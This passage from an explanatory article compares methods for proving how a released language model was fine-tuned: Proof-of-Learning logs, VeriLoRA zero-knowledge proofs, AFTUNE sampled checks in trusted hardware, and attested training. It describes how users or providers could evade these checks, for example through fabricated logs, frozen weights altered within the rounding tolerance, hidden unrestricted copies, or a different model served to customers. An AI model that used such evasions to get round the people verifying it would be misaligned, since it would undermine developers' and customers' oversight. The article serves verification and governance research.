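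Equality tests could still help to check whether a user's public service runs the file they submitted. After checking the weights in the file, the developer can run it and compare its answers with those of the service. Legitimate fine-tuning no longer causes a mismatch, because the fine-tuned file is now the trusted copy. Small substitutions could still go unnoticed, but *DiFR* offers a stricter comparison if both sides use the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. The file and the service should then produce almost exactly the same text, which makes it much harder for a substituted model to pass.

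## Proving how an update was computed

The developer needs the user's fine-tuned weights to compare them with the originals, but a hospital that fine-tuned a model on patient notes may refuse to share its weights in case they reveal the notes. A company that hosts fine-tuning may also refuse to show its customers the weights. In both cases, one party (the prover) has to convince another (the verifier) of how the update was computed without handing over the model.

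The prover might need to show only that the frozen weights still match the release. Showing that the trainable weights came from a stated procedure, such as 500 steps of LoRA training on a particular dataset, is a stronger claim and takes much more work to prove. Researchers have proposed proving it by repeating part of the training, using cryptography, or relying on protected hardware.

### Repeating part of a logged run

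The simplest way to check a computation is to do it again. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, applied this idea to training. The prover saves the weights every k steps and records which examples went into each step, along with settings such as the learning rate. The verifier starts from one set of saved weights, W_t, repeats the next k steps, and compares the result, W′, with the next set in the log. The step passes if

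d(W_{t+k}, W′_{t+k}) < δ

where d measures distance and δ is a tolerance. The verifier needs some tolerance because the same training step gives slightly different results on different processors. To save time, the verifier repeats only some of the steps, such as those with the largest updates.

A developer could check a mask this way, but should apply the tolerance only to the trainable weights. Training never changes a frozen weight, so it has no rounding noise, and the verifier can require an exact match. The masked step in the three-weight example gave (0.95, 2, 2.8). Another computer might get (0.9501, 2, 2.7999), which is 0.00014 away and would pass with a tolerance of 0.001. If that tolerance also covered the frozen weight, a log in which the user had moved it to 2.0005 would pass too, because it would be only 0.0005 away.

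The log is large under full fine-tuning, because each saved copy of a model with eight billion 16-bit weights is 16 gigabytes. With an adapter of four million weights, each copy is 8 megabytes, and the log needs just one copy of the base model. Privacy is the bigger drawback, because the verifier must see the weights and the training examples to repeat a step.

Later work found serious weaknesses. Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that someone can fabricate a passing log with less computation than honest training takes. They concluded that proving the check robust requires a better understanding of optimization in deep learning, partly because there is no precise model of how much noise is legitimate. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) adds that different training examples can produce nearly identical updates,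 so a passing log does not prove which data was used. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists scaling the method to the largest training runs as an unsolved problem, though fine-tuning runs are usually much shorter.

A fabricated log is less of a problem for a developer who only wants to know whether the frozen weights changed, because the developer can compare the final weights with the released ones without relying on the log. It matters much more if the developer also wants to know what the user trained the model on.

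### Proving LoRA training without revealing it

A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that the prover did a computation as stated, without revealing its private inputs. In *zkLoRA*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that produces such proofs for LoRA training, which they later renamed VeriLoRA. The proofs keep the base weights, the adapter and the training examples private.

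The prover first commits to the numbers in the computation, including the base weights, the adapter matrices A and B, and the intermediate results. A commitment hides these numbers but prevents the prover from changing them later. VeriLoRA then proves the three phases of each training step: the forward pass, the backward pass and the update to A and B:

A′ = A − η(∂L/∂A), B′ = B − η(∂L/∂B)

There is no update for the base weights. Five kinds of sub-proof cover the calculations:

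| Sub-proof | What it shows |
|---|---|
| zkMat | The prover multiplied and added matrices correctly, including in the adapter update |
| zkElementProd | The prover multiplied two matrices entry by entry correctly |
| zkTranspose | One matrix is another with its rows and columns exchanged |
| zkSwiGLU | The prover applied the feed-forward layers' activation function, and its slope, correctly |
| zkSoftmax | The prover converted attention scores into shares that add up to 1 correctly |

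zkMat avoids repeating the multiplication by turning lists of numbers into polynomials. The list (3, 5) becomes 3 + 2x, which equals 3 when x is 0 and 5 when x is 1. A false list, (3, 6), becomes 3 + 3x. The two polynomials agree only at x = 0, so comparing them at a random x will almost certainly expose the difference, since the system has about 2²⁵⁴ values to choose from. A method called the sumcheck protocol reduces a claim about a whole matrix product to a check at one random point.

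The other four sub-proofs use lookup tables, mainly because functions such as softmax are hard to express as additions and multiplications. Suppose a public table lists the squares of 1, 2 and 3. With a random number α = 10, each pair becomes a single value, input + α × output, so the table contains 11, 42 and 93. A prover who claims that the square of 2 is 5 gets 52, which is not in the table. The proof shows that every secret value appears in the table without revealing which entry it matches. Each of VeriLoRA's tables has 65,536 entries, and softmax needs five tables because its inputs cover a wide range.

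The random numbers must be unpredictable when the prover makes the commitments. VeriLoRA derives them by hashing everything the prover has already committed to, so the prover can generate the proof without interacting with the verifier.

### What the proofs cost

Liao and colleagues tested VeriLoRA on six language models using one NVIDIA A100 processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Each test covered one training step on one example.

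| Model | Time to make commitments | Size of commitments | Time to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 3B | 156 s | 136 MB | 1.87 s |
| OPT 6.7B | 285 s | 165 MB | 1.95 s |
| Llama-2 7B | 232 s | 183 MB | 2.23 s |
| Llama-3.2 11B | 299 s | 228 MB | 2.99 s |
| Llama-2 13B | 304 s | 225 MB | 3.49 s |
| OPT 13B | 554 s | 233 MB | 3.73 s |

Making the proof took another 122 seconds for the smallest model and 249 seconds for OPT 13B. Liao and colleagues do not report the size of the proof separately from the commitments.

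Verifying a single step is fast, but real training has many steps. At these speeds, proving 1,000 steps with one example each would take about 3.2 days for the 3B model and 9.3 days for OPT 13B, and verifying them would take between half an hour and an hour. Reusing the commitments to the frozen weights would shorten the proving time, but larger batches would lengthen it. Liao and colleagues describe earlier systems for smaller networks that combine the proofs of many steps into one, which would help the verifier here too.

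A valid proof shows that the prover followed particular formulas, so those formulas have to be right. One of the paper's gradient formulas appears to leave out the residual connection, a direct path from the attention layer's output to the end of the block. If the block returns o + f(o), its slope is 1 + f′(o), but the formula includes only the f′(o) term. The published code may handle this correctly, but a verifier would have to inspect it, or trust someone who had, to know what its proofs establish.

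### Linking the proof to the released model

VeriLoRA's frozen base weights do not change during the run, but this does not guarantee that they were the developer's weights at the start. If a user changes a frozen weight from 2 to 3, commits to the altered model, and then trains an adapter exactly as required, every proof will be valid. Liao and colleagues do not explain how a verifier would connect the committed weights to a published release.

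The developer could close this gap by publishing a commitment to each frozen tensor. The proof would use those commitments as public inputs, so it would fail for any other base weights. With an open-weight model, anyone could recompute the commitments from the released file, as long as the scheme added no secret random numbers to them. VeriLoRA already commits to its public lookup tables in this way.

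Ordinary tensor hashes would be harder to use because VeriLoRA works with polynomial commitments, and recomputing a SHA-256 hash of billions of weights inside a proof would take a lot of computation. The developer and user would also have to convert the weights to whole numbers in the same way, because proof systems cannot handle ordinary decimals directly. If both multiply a weight of 0.02 by 65,536 to get 1310.72, but one rounds up and the other rounds down, their commitments will differ.

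A user who only has to show which weights changed does not need to prove the training at all. If the mask freezes whole tensors, the user can commit to the fine-tuned model, and the verifier can check that its commitments for the frozen tensors match the published ones. If the user has merged an adapter, one equation for each adapted matrix is enough:

W′ = W + BA

The sizes of B and A limit the rank. The proof would also need a small allowance for rounding errors from merging. It would require one matrix product per adapted matrix for the entire run, whereas VeriLoRA proves a full forward and backward pass at every step. The other limits that Shang and colleagues define, on the norm and on the number of changed weights, also depend only on the difference between two models, so proving them would not require a record of the training either.

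This proof would take less computation, but it would not show which data the user trained on or how. Both matter to a customer who has paid for a particular training run.

### Checking a sample of the training

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who supply the data and settings to a cloud provider that trains a model and keeps its weights secret. The provider records hashes during training. Afterwards, a trusted execution environment on the provider's side repeats parts of the work that the customer selects. The customer learns whether each part passed without seeing the weights.

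AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few steps. In the main tests, training on 2,048 examples in batches of 16 took 128 steps. Grouping Llama-3.1-8B's 32 transformer layers in fours and the steps in eights gives 8 × 16 = 128 blocks. The provider saves the data that passes between blocks, and the weights and optimizer state at regular intervals, then sends the customer the hashes.

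To check a block, the protected environment confirms that the saved data matches the hashes. It then repeats the computation and compares the results with the saved ones, allowing for small rounding differences. Because the output of one block is the input to the next, the checks form a chain. The chain starts from the customer's data and a hash of the base model that the provider published before the contract began.

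The table gives the cost of training on 2,048 examples with these block sizes.

| Model and method | Ordinary training | Training with AFTUNE | Extra time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, full fine-tuning | 62.8 s | 76.1 s | 21% | 146.2 GB | 48.2 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, LoRA | 45.1 s | 52.5 s | 16% | 114.8 GB | 34.2 s |
| Qwen3-14B, full fine-tuning | 114.9 s | 134.9 s | 17% | 206.4 GB | 77.5 s |
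| Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 79.7 s | 90.1 s | 13% | 151.1 GB | 41.1 s |

This takes far less compute than a zero-knowledge proof. Ordinary LoRA training took about 0.022 seconds per example for Llama-3.1-8B. VeriLoRA's commitments alone took 232 seconds per example for the similarly sized Llama-2 7B, roughly 10,000 times as long. The hardware differed, and the examples may have differed in length, but these differences would not explain a gap of this size.

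Storage is the larger burden. LoRA reduces it only slightly because most of the stored data is activations and gradients passing between blocks, which are the same size whether or not the base weights are frozen. At the same rate, training Llama-3.1-8B on 20,000 examples would require more than a terabyte. The main figures are for plain gradient descent, and using AdamW instead raised the extra time for full fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B from 21% to 33% and storage to 206.6 gigabytes.

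### The chance of catching a change

Checking all 128 blocks of the Llama LoRA run, one after another, would take about 73 minutes, compared with less than a minute for the training itself. The customer can run checks in parallel or check only a sample. If dishonest work affects k blocks and the customer checks a random share π of all blocks, the chance of catching it is approximately

1 − (1 − π)^k

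| Share of blocks checked | 1 block affected | 4 blocks affected | 16 blocks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 19% | 56% |
| 10% | 10% | 34% | 81% |
| 30% | 30% | 76% | 99.7% |
| 50% | 50% | 94% | over 99.9% |

Skipping much of the training affects many blocks and is easy to detect, but a change to a single block is easy to miss, as with sampled tensors. Jin and colleagues argue that even a modest chance of detection deters a provider, who must commit to the hashes before knowing which blocks the customer will choose and could lose all trust if caught once. Their argument is plausible for a large cloud company but less so for an anonymous user with no reputation to protect.

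Frozen weights are easier to check than these figures suggest. Their hashes should be identical in every record, so the customer can compare all of them without repeating any training. The provider could still record the correct hashes while computing with altered weights, which the customer could detect only by repeating a block. An altered layer used throughout the run would affect 16 blocks, so repeating a random 10% of all blocks would catch it about 81% of the time. A customer worried about one particular layer could repeat only the blocks containing it.

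Smaller blocks make it easier to detect changes confined to a few layers or steps, but recording them adds more to the training time. For full fine-tuning of Qwen3-14B, blocks of two layers and four steps added 28% to the training time, compared with 11% for blocks of four layers and sixteen steps.

The rounding allowance could also hide deliberate changes. In Jin and colleagues' training tests, weight changes large enough to plant a hidden behaviour were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors. But when they checked the model's answers rather than its training, normal errors and harmful changes differed too little at 16-bit precision, so they recommend at least 32-bit precision for those checks.

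### Running the whole job in protected hardware

A trusted execution environment can also run the entire training job. In remote attestation, the processor signs a measurement of the software it has loaded, and the verifier checks that signature. To enforce a mask, the attested program could load the released weights, check their hashes, train only the permitted weights, and sign a hash of the result. No one would have to repeat the training, and the user's data could stay private.

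Memory and speed are the main obstacles. The protected environment in Jin and colleagues' tests had 16 gigabytes of memory. A model with eight billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, would fill that memory and leave no room for gradients or activations. They could train only their smallest model, an image classifier called ViT-Large, entirely inside the protected environment. Training took 210.7 seconds there, compared with 6.8 seconds outside.

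That environment ran on an ordinary processor. Graphics processors with their own protected modes are beginning to appear and could make attested fine-tuning much more practical, but Jin and colleagues say support is inconsistent across different kinds of AI hardware. AFTUNE therefore runs training on unprotected graphics processors and uses protected hardware only for the checks.

Each method asks the verifier to trust something different:

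| Method | What the verifier sees | What the verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning | The logged weights and training examples | That nobody fabricated the log, and that the sample and tolerance were adequate |
| VeriLoRA | Commitments and proofs | The cryptography, the formulas in the proof program, and a separate link to the released weights |
| AFTUNE | Hashes and the results of checks | The protected hardware, the checking program, and the sample and tolerance |
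| Attested training | A signed report on the software and its result | The protected hardware and the training program |

A flaw in the hardware would undermine both AFTUNE and attested training. Jin and colleagues do not cover attacks on the hardware. VeriLoRA does not depend on trusted hardware, which may justify its overhead when the two parties cannot agree on hardware they both trust. If the verifier can see the weights, comparing them directly is simpler than any of these methods.

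### Other copies and other models

A valid proof covers one training run and the model it produced. A user who downloads a model can train one copy under every restriction and another under none. The proof for the first copy would be valid, but it could not reveal that the second exists. This is true even of attested training, because the hardware attests only to the job it ran.

The user could also prove how one model was trained but serve a different one. AFTUNE partly addresses this by recording the computation behind each answer as well as the training. For Llama-3.1-8B with four-layer blocks, recording the answers added 4% to the response time and took 0.84 megabytes of storage per request. Checking one block of a request took 12.5 seconds. Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover answers, but Jin and colleagues put the overhead of one leading system at up to 15 minutes for a single token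 from a 13-billion-weight model. Both approaches cover only answers from a service that agrees to take part.

A correct training run can still produce an unsafe model. VeriLoRA hides the training examples, so a user could prove that they had trained an adapter correctly without revealing that every example was harmful. To rule this out, a developer would also need evidence about the data. The user could commit to a dataset that a trusted party had inspected and prove that every batch came from it. The developer would still have to test the resulting model.

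### Who would have a reason to supply a proof

Jia and colleagues considered two kinds of prover. A model's owner may need to show in a dispute that they trained it, and a worker who does part of a large training job must prove the work to whoever commissioned it. A company that hosts fine-tuning has a similar incentive, because customers cannot see the training they pay for. In an example from Jin and colleagues, a customer pays for three passes through 100,000 examples and receives a model trained for one pass on 50,000. An honest host could use proofs to distinguish itself from one that does less training than customers paid for.

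Users are most likely to prove how they computed an update when they want something in return. A hospital might refuse to buy a medical assistant without evidence that its maker left certain layers unchanged, or a hosting site might display models with proofs more prominently. Someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model at home usually has no customer to reassure, and a proof from someone who removed the model's refusals would show that they had broken the rules.

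Such a buyer or site could reject models without proofs. Everyone else would have reason to suspect a missing proof only if most honest users supplied one, and few would spend days proving a run that took less than a minute. Comparing commitments to frozen tensors takes so little compute that many more users might agree to it, but it would show only that those tensors match the release.
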